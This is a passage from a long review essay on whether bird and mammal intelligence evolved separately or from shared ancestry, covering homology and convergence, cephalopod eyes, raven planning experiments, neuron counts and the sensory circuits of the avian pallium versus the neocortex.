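# Shared ancestry and the similarity of bird and mammal intelligence

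## Inherited, parallel and convergent similarity

Crows and chimpanzees behave similarly in some intelligence tests. Crows count and use tools, and ravens plan for the future, though their brains weigh around ten grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Birds also lack a neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain that scientists long believed was responsible for advanced thought. Many biologists conclude that intelligence evolved more than once, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes recent evidence for this.

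Birds and mammals both descend from a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago and already had a forebrain, several kinds of neuron and the genes that build them. Intelligence may have evolved twice, either from nothing or from these shared parts. The attractor inference is the argument that because evolution reached a form of cognition several times, other optimising processes, including the training of AI systems, will tend to reach it too. The argument is weaker to the extent that birds and mammals began with the same parts.

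### Four kinds of resemblance

Richard Owen, a British anatomist writing before Darwin, defined a homologue as the same organ in different animals, however much its shape and use might vary. He explained this sameness by a common type or plan. *On the hodological criterion for homology*, a paper on nerve connections as evidence of common descent, recounts how biologists later used evolutionary theory to reinterpret these comparisons. Homology now means similarity that species have inherited from a common ancestor. A human arm and a whale's flipper are homologous because both descend from the foreleg of an early four-limbed animal.

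Two structures can be homologous at one level and not at another, so a claim of homology has to specify the level. *Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs* (Shubin, Tabin and Carroll, 1997) uses the wings of birds and bats as an example. The wings are homologous as forelimbs because the common ancestor of birds and bats had forelegs. That ancestor could not fly, and *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (McCune and Schimenti, 2012) adds that the wings are not homologous as wings at any level.

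In convergent evolution, similar traits evolve separately from different starting points or by different developmental means. Bats and insects both fly, but a bat's wing is a modified foreleg, while the insect wing probably began as a gill-like lobe on the leg of an aquatic ancestor.

Parallel evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait from the same inherited starting point and by similar developmental means. Toe loss is a good example and, like the comparison of crows and apes, it spans reptiles (the group that includes birds) and mammals. When lizards, dinosaurs and hoofed mammals evolved fewer toes, the first, second and fifth were nearly always among the first to go, and the third, the fourth or both remained. Shubin and colleagues connect this pattern with the way an embryo builds a foot. When experimenters disable single Hox genes in mice (genes that help to mark out positions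 along the body and limbs), the inner digits tend to be the most stable, and the first digits affected are typically those that form last. Horses and lizards lost their toes separately, but both started with the same inherited foot, in which the same toes were the most easily lost.

In deep homology, separately evolved structures are built with genetic or cellular machinery inherited from a common ancestor. Shubin and colleagues used the term in 1997 for what geneticists had found in the limbs of flies and vertebrates. The limbs themselves are not homologous, because animals on the branches between flies and vertebrates, such as the simplest relatives of the vertebrates, have nothing comparable. But the genes that lay them out are much the same. A gene called *hedgehog* marks the rear half of the developing fly wing, and its vertebrate counterpart, *Sonic hedgehog*, marks the rear of the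 developing chick wing. Switching on either gene at the front of the limb produces a mirror-image duplicate. Related genes also mark the limb's upper side and growing edge in both animals.

Flies and vertebrates may have independently recruited the same genes for limbs from other functions. Or their common ancestor may already have used these genes together to shape some outgrowth of the body wall, not necessarily a limb. Shubin and colleagues preferred the second explanation, largely because of a gene called *Distal-less*. It encodes a transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off, and it is active at the tips of outgrowths in six animal phyla, from insect legs to the tube feet of starfish. Hundreds of transcription factors were available, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same one had been recruited six times independently. In *Deep homology and the origins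 of evolutionary novelty*, Shubin, Tabin and Carroll (2009) extended their argument to animal eyes and beetle horns, holding that such novelties arose through changes to much older genetic circuits.

### The camera eye

The eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squids and cuttlefish) are the textbook example of convergence. Both are camera eyes, with a single chamber, a lens at the front and a retina at the back. The last common ancestor of the two groups lived more than 500 million years ago and had no image-forming eye, according to Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*.

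Vertebrate and cephalopod eyes develop differently, which fits a separate origin. *The PAX Genes*, a review of one family of developmental genes, describes how the vertebrate retina grows out of the neural plate, the tissue that becomes the brain, while the lens and cornea come from the surface of the embryo. A cephalopod eye starts as a thickened patch on the surface, which a lip of cells then encloses. The back of the resulting pouch becomes the retina and the front becomes the lens, according to *Krüppel-like factor/specificity protein evolution in the Spiralia*, a study of genes involved in making that lens. In the finished eye, light reaches a squid's photoreceptors directly, whereas in a vertebrate it has to cross several layers of cells first. The vertebrate retina also contains neurons that process the image. The squid retina has photoreceptors and supporting cells but no such neurons,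 and large optic lobes behind the eye process the image instead. One group of lens proteins is found only in cephalopods, and the bobtail squid has 193 copies of the genes for that group.

The eyes are convergent as organs, but some of their parts are inherited. The most famous is *Pax6*, a gene for a transcription factor that vertebrates, insects and molluscs all inherited. When Georg Halder and colleagues switched on *Pax6* in fly larvae, in tissue that does not normally make eyes, the tissue grew the facets of a fly's compound eye, even when the gene came from a mouse. *Primer and interviews*, an overview of the molecular side of evolution, presents the experiment as one of the first illustrations of deep homology. The experiment also encouraged the idea that *Pax6* is a master gene for eyes everywhere, and that all eyes evolved from one ancestral organ.

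Cephalopods fit this idea badly. In *The Pax gene family*, Navet, Buresi and colleagues (2017) found that *Pax6* was active in the brain and in the tissues around the eye of developing cuttlefish embryos, but never in the retina. They list other eyes that develop without the gene, including those of horseshoe crabs and the larval eyes of the fly. Gavriouchkina and colleagues detected only faint *Pax6* activity in the photoreceptors of adult squid. Navet and colleagues leave open the possibility that the cephalopod retina once depended on the gene and later stopped doing so. McCune and Schimenti conclude instead that vertebrates and cephalopods recruited *Pax6* for their eyes independently. If they are right, both groups inherited the gene but not its use in building a camera eye. Evidence that two groups inherited a gene is not enough to show that they also inherited its function.

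The light-sensitive cells are a better candidate for common inheritance. Animals have two main types of photoreceptor. In ciliary photoreceptors, the light-sensitive pigment sits on a modified cilium, a hair-like projection of the cell; in rhabdomeric ones, it sits on tightly packed folds of the cell surface. Vertebrates see with ciliary cells, the rods and cones, whereas cephalopods see with rhabdomeric cells. But when Gavriouchkina and colleagues compared gene activity in squid cells with that in the chicken retina and the fly visual system, the results favoured a common ancestor that had both types.

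Each lineage would then have built its retina around a different inherited cell. The comparison also showed some similarity between squid photoreceptors and vertebrate retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Some of these ganglion cells contain a rhabdomeric pigment. A squid's photoreceptors may therefore be more closely related to vertebrate ganglion cells than to vertebrate photoreceptors, which do the same job. Matching a crow's neurons with a chimpanzee's by function could likewise pair cells that are not each other's closest relatives.

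### The blurred line between parallel and convergent evolution

Jeff Arendt and David Reznick questioned the distinction between parallel and convergent evolution in *Convergence and parallelism reconsidered* (2008). They argued that it assumes close relatives evolve the same trait through the same genes and distant relatives through different ones, which is often untrue. Populations within one species sometimes evolve the same trait through different genes, and distantly related species sometimes evolve it through the same gene. They wrote that the two terms at best mark the ends of a continuum, and that "convergent" would be enough to describe all of it.

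They have a point, and usage supports them. *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression* covers a group in which eyes evolved at least nine times. It describes the eyes as convergent, then says that the recruitment of inherited light-sensing components into them is called deep homology or parallel evolution. Whether two lineages had the "same starting point" depends largely on whether one compares organs or cells. Octopuses and vertebrates very probably started with the same kinds of cell, though not with the same eye.

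Relatedness still matters on average, because lineages that diverged long ago are less likely to reach a trait by the same molecular route. The terms "parallel" and "convergent" are therefore still useful shorthand, as long as writers also specify what the two lineages shared at the start and what each added. For crows and apes, these details matter more than the label, because a similarity called "convergent" could involve almost any amount of inherited machinery.

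Deep homology has a difficulty of its own. Biologists usually explain shared genetic machinery by some precursor in the common ancestor, such as an ancestral outgrowth or cell type. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, show that selection can produce the same pattern without one. Their model treats an organ as a list of traits and its development as the work of a set of regulatory genes, each of which has a fixed effect on each trait. An organism reaches the best possible form when its gene activity satisfies a set of linear equations:

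*CX = z*

Here *X* lists how active each regulatory gene is, *z* lists the trait values that selection favours, and *C* contains the effect of every gene on every trait. When there are fewer traits than genes, the equations can have infinitely many solutions, and separate lineages can evolve different ones, but with as many traits as genes there is at most one solution. For example, if the activities of two genes only have to add up to 10, any pair with that sum works, such as 1 and 9 or 5 and 5. If the first must also exceed the second by 2, only 6 and 4 works.

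Jiang and colleagues simulated 20 lineages with 50 regulatory genes each. They let the lineages drift apart, then selected all of them for the same target. The more traits the target included, the more alike the lineages' gene activity became.

This complicates the comparison of bird and mammal brains, because cognition surely depends on many traits at once. Two complex circuits could use similar gene programs without descending from a common ancestral circuit. However, the simulations cast doubt only on the inherited precursor. The model assumes inherited genes, since all the simulated lineages have the same regulatory genes, and those genes have the same effects at the start. When Jiang and colleagues allowed those effects to evolve, the lineages' gene activity stayed more varied.

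### The amniote family tree and the forebrain

Mammals, birds and other reptiles make up the amniotes. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago, and its descendants soon split into two branches, one leading to mammals and the other to reptiles. The reptile branch later divided into one group containing lizards, snakes and the lizard-like tuatara, and another containing turtles, crocodilians and birds. Crocodilians are the closest living relatives of birds. The ancestors of amphibians split off before the amniotes appeared, and those of most living fishes split off earlier still.

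A crow is therefore more closely related to a gecko than to any mammal. This is easy to forget when comparing only crows and apes, and it makes lizards, turtles and crocodiles more important than their behaviour might suggest.

All these animals have a pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain. In mammals most of it forms the neocortex, whose six layers of neurons receive information from the senses, process it and send the results to other parts of the brain. The rest of the mammalian pallium includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala.

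The bird pallium is just as prominent, but most of it consists of neuron clusters with no such layers. The two divisions that matter most here are the hyperpallium, at the top, and the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) below it, a large unlayered mass that handles much of the sensory processing in birds and other reptiles.

The embryo makes the comparison harder. Early in development the pallium already consists of distinct regions, which anatomists can recognise in one vertebrate after another by the transcription factors active in them. The excitatory neurons of the neocortex, which use the chemical glutamate to raise the activity of their targets, come from the region called the dorsal pallium. So does the hyperpallium. The excitatory neurons of the DVR come mainly from a neighbouring region, the ventral pallium, which in mammals gives rise mostly to the pallial part of the amygdala and to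 the piriform cortex, an area concerned with smell. (Inhibitory neurons, which use the chemical GABA to lower the activity of their targets, have a different history.)

The neocortex corresponds to the hyperpallium by where it develops, but its wiring also strikingly resembles that of the DVR. This mismatch led to a dispute of several decades between the anatomists Harvey Karten, who compared adult circuits, and Luis Puelles, who compared embryos.

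### What each kind of evidence can show

No fossil preserves the brain circuits of the first amniotes, so biologists reconstruct them from living animals. They mainly look at where in the embryo a structure comes from, the order in which its neurons arise, which genes are active in its cells, and which living species have it.

If two structures grow from different embryonic regions, and those regions have kept their identity across the vertebrates, the structures are unlikely to come from the same ancestral structure. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, go further and count only cell types from the same region as homologous. But a shared region doesn't show that circuits were inherited from a common ancestor. It makes the hyperpallium and the neocortex homologous in the way that a bird's wing and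 a bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs, and their circuits could have arisen before or after the two lineages split. Region and cell type may also be less strictly linked than the 2025 paper's rule requires. Another research team, whose work Quanta Magazine describes, found that bird neurons from different embryonic regions can mature into the same type.

The order in which neurons are born can also help show whether bird and mammal circuits share an origin. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues injected chick embryos with EdU, a compound that cells build into their DNA when they copy it before dividing. Neurons born around the time of an injection keep the label, so the researchers could see which parts of a circuit formed first and compare the order with the known one for the mammalian neocortex. If two circuits follow the same elaborate sequence, that is some evidence of a common program. A different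 sequence is harder to interpret, because the circuits may have evolved independently, or the order may have changed in one lineage after both inherited the circuit.

Studies of gene activity now usually rely on single-cell RNA sequencing, which records which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. It lets researchers compare neurons across species by thousands of genes at once instead of by shape or position. The method's weakness is that evolution reuses genes, so structures with different origins can use the same ones. Neal, McCulloch and colleagues (2022), in *Co-option of the limb patterning program in cephalopod eye development*, found that squid embryos make the lens of the eye using a set of genes known for laying out limbs. A whole network of genes with the same interactions is stronger evidence of common origin than any single gene, although the simulations by Jiang and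 colleagues suggest that even extensive similarity in gene activity can arise under selection alone. Differences are also ambiguous, because neurons with a common origin have had 320 million years to diverge.

The distribution of a trait across living species provides a check that embryos and genes cannot. Suppose that birds and mammals have a trait that crocodilians, turtles, and lizards and their kin all lack. If the first amniotes had it, the pattern requires four changes: one gain and three separate losses. Two independent gains would explain it with only two changes, so independent evolution is more likely. If lizards, turtles and amphibians also have the trait, a single early origin becomes the simpler explanation. Counting changes this way assumes that gains and losses are equally likely, which is doubtful for complex structures because they are probably easier to lose than to gain.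 The result also depends on how many species have been examined. A gecko cannot be treated as an ancestor, because its lineage has been evolving for as long as the crow's.

### Developmental system drift

The first two kinds of evidence concern how embryos build traits. Differences in development are only limited evidence against shared inheritance, because an inherited trait can stay the same while the way embryos build it changes. Biologists call this developmental system drift.

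Two species can inherit the same organ from a common ancestor but come to build it with noticeably different genetic instructions, because selection acts more on the finished organ than on how it develops. Suppose that two genes in an embryo can do the same job. If a mutation disables one of them, the other may do the job alone, and the animal looks as it did before. Many such substitutions can accumulate over many millions of years.

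Every insect inherited a segmented body, but the gap genes and pair-rule genes, which make the early divisions of the embryo, vary from one kind of insect to another. The segment polarity genes, which act later, appear to be the same in all insects. McCune and Schimenti relate this case to the biologist Günter Wagner's proposal that a small core network of genes gives an organ its identity and persists while the steps around it change.

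Drift affects the argument about the pallium. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reason that if birds and mammals had inherited their sensory circuits from a common ancestor, the development of those circuits would have stayed the same too. By the strictest form of that reasoning, insect segments would not count as inherited, although nobody doubts that they were. The different embryonic routes in chick and mouse are therefore evidence that the circuits evolved separately, but not proof.

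The opposite mistake is to attribute every difference between embryos to drift, since no observation of an embryo could then count against homology. A claim of drift needs independent evidence. The evidence is clear for insects, since all the living groups descend from segmented ancestors and still have the core network. For the sensory circuits of birds and mammals, it would have to be signs of the same ancestral circuit in lizards, turtles and crocodiles, or a core set of regulatory genes that the matching neurons still share.

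## Corvid and ape behaviour, and what their common ancestor could do

Corvids are a family of about 120 bird species that includes crows, ravens, jays, magpies and jackdaws. For more than twenty years psychologists have compared them with great apes on tasks that involve tools, hidden food, waiting and the behaviour of others. Whether the two groups became intelligent separately depends on how alike they are, and on how much the first amniotes could already do.

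### The case for convergence

In *The Mentality of Crows*, Emery and Clayton (2004) argued that corvids and apes share four mental tools: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (imagining possible future events). One of their examples was Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow that bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Another was an experiment with western scrub jays, which hide food and steal food that other jays have hidden. The jays hid food either alone or while another jay watched, and later recovered it in private. Jays that had stolen food before moved their own food to new places, but only if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen did not move their food. Emery and Clayton suggested that the thieves used their own experience of stealing to anticipate theft.

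Because ape and corvid brains look so different, Emery and Clayton concluded that the two groups had gone through "divergent brain evolution with convergent mental evolution". They compared the visible layout of the brains, which doesn't show how much the cells and circuits differ.

Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, wrote that a similarity is convergent only if the common ancestor lacked the trait. They also borrowed a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr between the problem an animal solves, the steps its mind goes through to solve it, and how its neurons carry out those steps. Betty the crow used a hook to get food from the bottom of a tube, and orangutans have done it by spitting water into the tube until the food floated up. They solved the same kind of problem, but that doesn't show that they reasoned in the same way.

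Seed and colleagues also described the less exciting possibility that crows and apes might both get their results by exploring and by associative learning, the gradual linking of sights and actions with rewards. Both groups would have inherited that kind of learning, so the similarity would be homologous or parallel, not convergent.

### Ravens that save tools and tokens

The best-known evidence for planning in corvids comes from five hand-raised ravens. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested them on tool use and bartering to answer critics who thought that earlier evidence from jays reflected only a specialised instinct for hiding food. Ravens have no such instinct for either task, since wild ravens do not habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter.

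Four ravens took part in each task. In the tool task, the birds learned to open a box of food with a stone. The next day they saw the baited box but had no stone, and the experimenter then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. They got the box back 15 minutes after choosing. In the bartering task, the ravens learned to exchange a token for food, and later had to pick the token from a similar tray before the person who traded with them returned.

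On average, the ravens chose the stone and used it in 11 of 14 trials. They chose the token 143 times out of 144, when guessing would have given about 36, and exchanged 78% of the tokens they took. After a 17-hour overnight delay, their success rates were 89% for the tool and 96% for the token, though each bird had only six trials per task.

Two further experiments tested self-control. Kabadayi and Osvath added a small piece of food to the tray, so that a raven had to pass it up to get better food 15 minutes later. The ravens chose the stone or token in nearly three quarters of the trials. When the tray contained neither, they always took the food. When they could use the stone or token almost at once, they chose it every time.

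Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan as well as apes. Since monkeys have failed planning tasks, they thought the ability had evolved once in the ape lineage and again in corvids. In a Lund University press release, Osvath came very close to the attractor inference when he said that the result "suggests that evolution likes to re-run good productions".

Johan Lind questioned whether the ravens had planned at all. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the raven experiments, and an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos, with a learning model similar to some used in AI. The simulated animal stores two kinds of value. One, *v*, is the value of doing something in response to a particular sight. The other, *w*, is the value of the sight itself. Whenever an action takes the animal from one sight to the next, both values change:

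*Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)*

*Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)*

Here *u′* is the inborn value of whatever comes next (high for food), *w′* is its learned value, and *α* is the speed of learning. Lind set *α* to 0.2, the value of the good food to 6, and the value of the small piece to 2.

Suppose the token and the person who accepts it are worth nothing to a raven at first. After one exchange, the sight of the person is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second exchange, some of that value passes back to the token, which is now worth 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After the 35 training exchanges that the real ravens had, the token would be worth almost 6, about three times as much as the small piece of food. This ignores the small penalty that Lind gave each action. A raven could therefore leave the food and take the token without imagining the later exchange.

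The simulations reproduced the main pattern of the raven results, including the lower scores when food was on the tray and the almost perfect scores when the delay was removed. The simulated ravens did worse with the tool than the real ones, perhaps because the real birds had long experience of objects and experiments. In a simpler version, where the sight of an object could not acquire value, the simulated ravens failed completely and came to prefer the small piece of food.

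Kabadayi and Osvath gave two arguments against this kind of explanation. The ravens chose correctly on all eight of their first trials, before they could have formed a habit. They also chose the stone or token more often when the reward was close in time, which suggests that they took the delay into account rather than simply valuing the object. But in Lind's model, training gives the object its value before the first trial. The model also predicts better scores without a delay, since every correct choice then leads straight to food. Besides, the ravens did the experiment without a delay last, after many more rewarded trials.

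Lind showed that associative learning could produce these results, not that the ravens relied on it. A better test would withhold rewards during the trials so that the birds could not keep learning. There is also evidence that birds can solve some problems without training. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, describes inexperienced chicks that got around a barrier by first moving away from what they wanted. But that is a spatial problem, and solving it is only weak evidence of planning.

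### The transparent cylinder

A simpler test of self-control uses a tube that is open at both ends. An animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube, which the experimenter then replaces with a transparent one. The animal passes if it goes to an open end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the tube wall. An earlier comparison of 36 species, mostly primates, found that those with the largest brains did best.

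In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the test to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, with ten trials each. The table shows their scores alongside those of some mammals from the earlier comparison.

| Species | Correct trials (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
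| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97 | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95 | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95 | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 | 7.3 |

The corvids clearly matched the apes in motor self-regulation, despite having far smaller brains. Coyotes and capuchins also matched the apes, and *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports the same result for cats. A high score is therefore not a sign of specifically ape-like intelligence.

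Experience also matters. Four of the seven bird species in the earlier comparison improved from trial to trial, perhaps because they were learning about transparent surfaces, which were already familiar to all the corvids. *Learning and motor inhibitory control in crows and domestic chickens* reports that crows did well and chickens poorly, and suggests that crows may benefit from their habit of hiding food and leaving it for later.

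### A test battery for ravens and apes

A single task can favour one species by accident, so a broad set of tasks makes a fairer comparison. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted a test battery that other researchers had used with chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. It covers space, quantities, causes, communication, social learning and "theory of mind", the understanding of what others know or want. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months, although one stopped taking part during the second round. Their scores barely changed with age.

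The ravens did about as well as the apes on the quantity and theory-of-mind tasks. They did worse on spatial tasks, such as following food as it moved between hiding places, and slightly worse on causal and communicative tasks. The paper's summary slightly overstates these last results by calling them very similar to those of adult apes. The label "theory of mind" is also generous, since one of the two tasks only required the birds to follow a person's gaze, as Pika and colleagues acknowledge.

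Macaques and baboons had already done nearly as well as apes on this battery, so the ravens' match with apes is less significant than it seems. Four parrot species, by contrast, performed at chance level. Pika and colleagues suspect that upbringing made a difference, because the two people who tested the ravens had raised them, whereas the parrots' testers had not raised the parrots. They also warn against generalising from eight ravens to all ravens, let alone all corvids. The *NSF Workshop Report* on intelligent behaviour across animals (2025) describes crows' abilities as comparable to those of "some primates", which fits the evidence better than comparing them with apes in particular.

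### Inferring the abilities of an extinct ancestor

Biologists infer the abilities of extinct animals from their living relatives, as they do with brain circuits. If the relatives on both sides of an extinct group in the family tree share an ability, the group probably had it too. If only one side has it, the ability probably arose on that side. Palaeontologists call this method extant phylogenetic bracketing.

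*Gaze following in Archosauria* (Zeiträg, Reber and Osvath, 2023) examines how animals follow another's gaze. Many animals look where another animal is looking, which takes little more than a reflex. Looking behind a barrier to find what another animal can see is harder, because the onlooker has to move to a new viewpoint. Human infants follow a gaze into the distance at three to six months, but don't follow one around a barrier until about eighteen months.

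The researchers tested six American alligators, to represent the crocodilians, and six birds from each of four species: emus, rheas, tinamous and red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. Emus, rheas and tinamous are palaeognaths, a group that split from all other living birds about 110 million years ago. Their brains have changed comparatively little.

Two animals of the same species faced each other through a mesh. The experimenters used a lure that the second animal could not see, such as a laser dot, food or a coloured ball, to make the first look up, to the side or behind a barrier. They repeated the trials without the first animal to check that the second was not reacting to the lure itself.

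The four bird species and the alligators all followed a gaze into the distance, the birds in 63 to 72% of trials and the alligators in 24%. All four bird species also looked behind a barrier, but the alligators did not. When the birds found nothing, they often looked back at the other bird, as if to check where it was looking. The alligators never did this.

Every mammal, bird and other reptile that researchers have tested can follow a gaze into the distance, so the first amniotes probably could too. Fewer can follow a gaze behind a barrier. Among mammals, researchers have found this ability only in apes, monkeys, wolves and dogs, and the only lizard species tested, the bearded dragon, failed. Zeiträg and colleagues conclude that the ability evolved separately in mammals and in early birds or their dinosaur ancestors.

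The evidence for separate origins is weak. If the first amniotes could look behind barriers, the known results require three changes: one gain and two losses, in lizards and in crocodilians. Separate origins in birds and mammals require two gains, which is only one change fewer, and that difference depends on six alligators and one species of lizard. If turtles turned out to look behind barriers, both explanations would need three changes. The alligators may also have had more ability than the test revealed. When another alligator looked up, they turned to look behind themselves, which could be an early form of the skill or a habit suited to life at the water's surface.

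The result for birds is firmer. Ravens can look behind barriers, but emus and junglefowl can too, so ravens probably inherited the ability from an early bird that lived long before corvids existed. This changes the comparison with apes, because an ability that corvids and apes share may have evolved before corvids did.

### Neuron numbers

Brain size is a poor guide to neuron count. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, the group that includes corvids. *Bird brains*, a commentary on brain size and self-control, summarises their finding that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. This helps explain how a raven with a 14.5 cm³ brain can compete with a chimpanzee.

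To find out when neuron numbers rose, biologists also needed counts from other reptiles. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues counted neurons in 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles and 37 species of birds for *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022), and combined the results with earlier counts to cover 251 species. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as expected for a reptile of the same weight. The goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has 164 million neurons, about twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile.

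Kverková and colleagues then looked for points on the family tree where the relation between brain mass and neuron number had changed. They found four major increases in more than 300 million years: at the origin of birds, at the origin of mammals, in monkeys and apes, and in a group of birds that includes hawks, owls, parrots and songbirds. They found no major change among the other reptiles. Since lizards, turtles and crocodilians all have low neuron numbers, separate increases in birds and mammals are a simpler explanation than a single increase in their common ancestor. This is much stronger evidence for separate evolution than the gaze experiments provide.

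However, birds and mammals both added neurons to brain parts they had inherited, rather than evolving a new kind of brain. They added them chiefly to the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the pallium. Kverková and colleagues suggest that becoming warm-blooded made the extra neurons possible in both lineages. Neurons use energy even at rest, but adding more raises total energy use relatively little in an animal that already uses a lot to keep warm. The naked mole-rat, a mammal that barely regulates its temperature, has a reptile-like density of neurons in its telencephalon.

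Birds and mammals also distribute their neurons differently across the brain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

A neuron count is not a measure of intelligence either. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), part of a dispute over the brains of dinosaurs such as *Tyrannosaurus*, points out that body mass accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in telencephalic neuron numbers among mammals, and about 90% among primates. Much of the difference between two species' counts may therefore reflect their size.

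### Inherited abilities and later gains

The first amniotes could almost certainly learn by association, since most vertebrates and many invertebrates can, and they probably followed one another's gaze into the distance. Birds and mammals later evolved large numbers of neurons separately. The ability to follow a gaze behind barriers probably also evolved later and separately in the two groups, but this is less certain.

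Other abilities seem to have appeared later, within birds. Emery and Clayton describe experiments in which animals learned a long series of choices between two objects. Corvids, monkeys and apes picked up a general rule: stay with a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that was not. Pigeons learned each new pair from scratch. If pigeons are typical of other birds, corvids gained this ability after their lineage split from that of pigeons. Regular toolmaking is even more recent. Seed and colleagues note that only one corvid, the New Caledonian crow, routinely makes and uses tools in the wild, so the first corvids probably did not.

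Planning is the ability whose origin is hardest to trace, because the answer depends on how ravens and apes do it. If they choose a token because they imagine exchanging it later, they probably evolved that ability separately, since monkeys have failed similar tasks. If they choose it because training has made it valuable, both rely on a kind of learning that long predates the first amniotes.

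## The sensory circuits of the bird forebrain and the neocortex

Birds and mammals both added neurons to the pallium, where they process what they see, hear and feel. In both groups, the neurons that process this sensory information form a three-stage circuit. Anatomists have argued since the 1960s about whether the first amniotes already had this circuit or it evolved more than once.

### A circuit with three stages

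Signals from the senses reach the pallium through the thalamus, a group of relay centres deeper in the forebrain. In the pallium, an input neuron receives the signal and passes it to an integrating neuron, which combines it with other signals. The integrating neuron activates an output neuron, whose long fibre leaves the pallium for the thalamus, the brainstem or other parts of the brain. All three neurons are excitatory.

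In the neocortex, the three kinds of neuron lie in different layers. Birds have two such circuits, one in the DVR and one in the hyperpallium, and in each circuit every kind of neuron has its own cluster or band. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues match the parts of these circuits to those of the neocortex as follows.

| Role | Neocortex | DVR | Hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated hyperpallium |
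| Integration | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular hyperpallium |
| Output | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical hyperpallium |

The entopallium deals with vision. Hearing has an input area of its own, called Field L, at the back of the nidopallium.

Signals from the eye reach a bird's pallium by two routes. One passes through the midbrain and then the thalamus, and ends in the DVR. The other goes directly to the thalamus and ends in the hyperpallium. Mammals have the same two routes, but both lead to the neocortex. According to the review *Pallial patterning and the origin of the isocortex*, the direct route ends in the primary visual cortex and the midbrain route in other visual areas. The neocortex therefore handles visual input that birds divide between the DVR and the hyperpallium, and anatomists have proposed each of these structures as its counterpart.

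The three-stage scheme leaves out the ventral mesopallium, a part of the DVR that receives signals from both the entopallium and the dorsal nidopallium and sends signals to the arcopallium. In *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the links between the entopallium and one part of the mesopallium in pigeons, using a virus that spreads from each infected neuron to the next. An injection into the entopallium labelled many neurons in the mesopallium, but an injection into the mesopallium labelled few in the entopallium. Some mesopallial neurons received signals from a spot in the entopallium and sent signals back to it.

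Pigeons use this part of the mesopallium to recognise objects and learn categories. A comparison with mammals that covers only the three stations from input to output therefore omits an important part of what the DVR's visual circuit does.

### Karten's case for an inherited circuit

Early anatomists thought the neuron clusters of the bird forebrain were enlarged basal ganglia, structures below the pallium that help to control movement. Many concluded that birds acted largely by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to map the connections in the brains of pigeons, and later of owls, chickens and other birds. Quanta Magazine reports that he found circuits like those of the neocortex in these clusters.

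Karten's main evidence came from the sensory pathways that pass through the midbrain. In birds, the fibres that carry sound and visual information along these pathways end in the nidopallium and entopallium. The corresponding fibres in mammals end in the neocortex in a very similar way. At about the same time, the neuroanatomist André Parent found that the DVR lacks an enzyme typical of the basal ganglia. Together, these results established that the DVR belongs to the pallium.

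In 1969 Karten went further and proposed that particular clusters in the DVR were homologous to particular layers of the neocortex. On this view, the first amniotes already had the whole chain of neurons. Birds and other reptiles kept it in the DVR. In mammals, the same neurons moved during development from the ventral pallium into the growing neocortex, where they settled as layers. Karten later argued in *Vertebrate brains and evolutionary connectomics* that the pathways for hearing, vision and touch are homologous in their cells, circuits and genes, and he still attributed the different layouts to a change in migration.

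The hypothesis explains a series of matching connections by a single inheritance from a common ancestor. Its weak point is the proposed migration. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues cite experiments showing that a single progenitor (a dividing cell that produces neurons) in the embryonic neocortex can make every excitatory type in the circuit. The input and output neurons evidently don't need to migrate to the neocortex from the ventral pallium.

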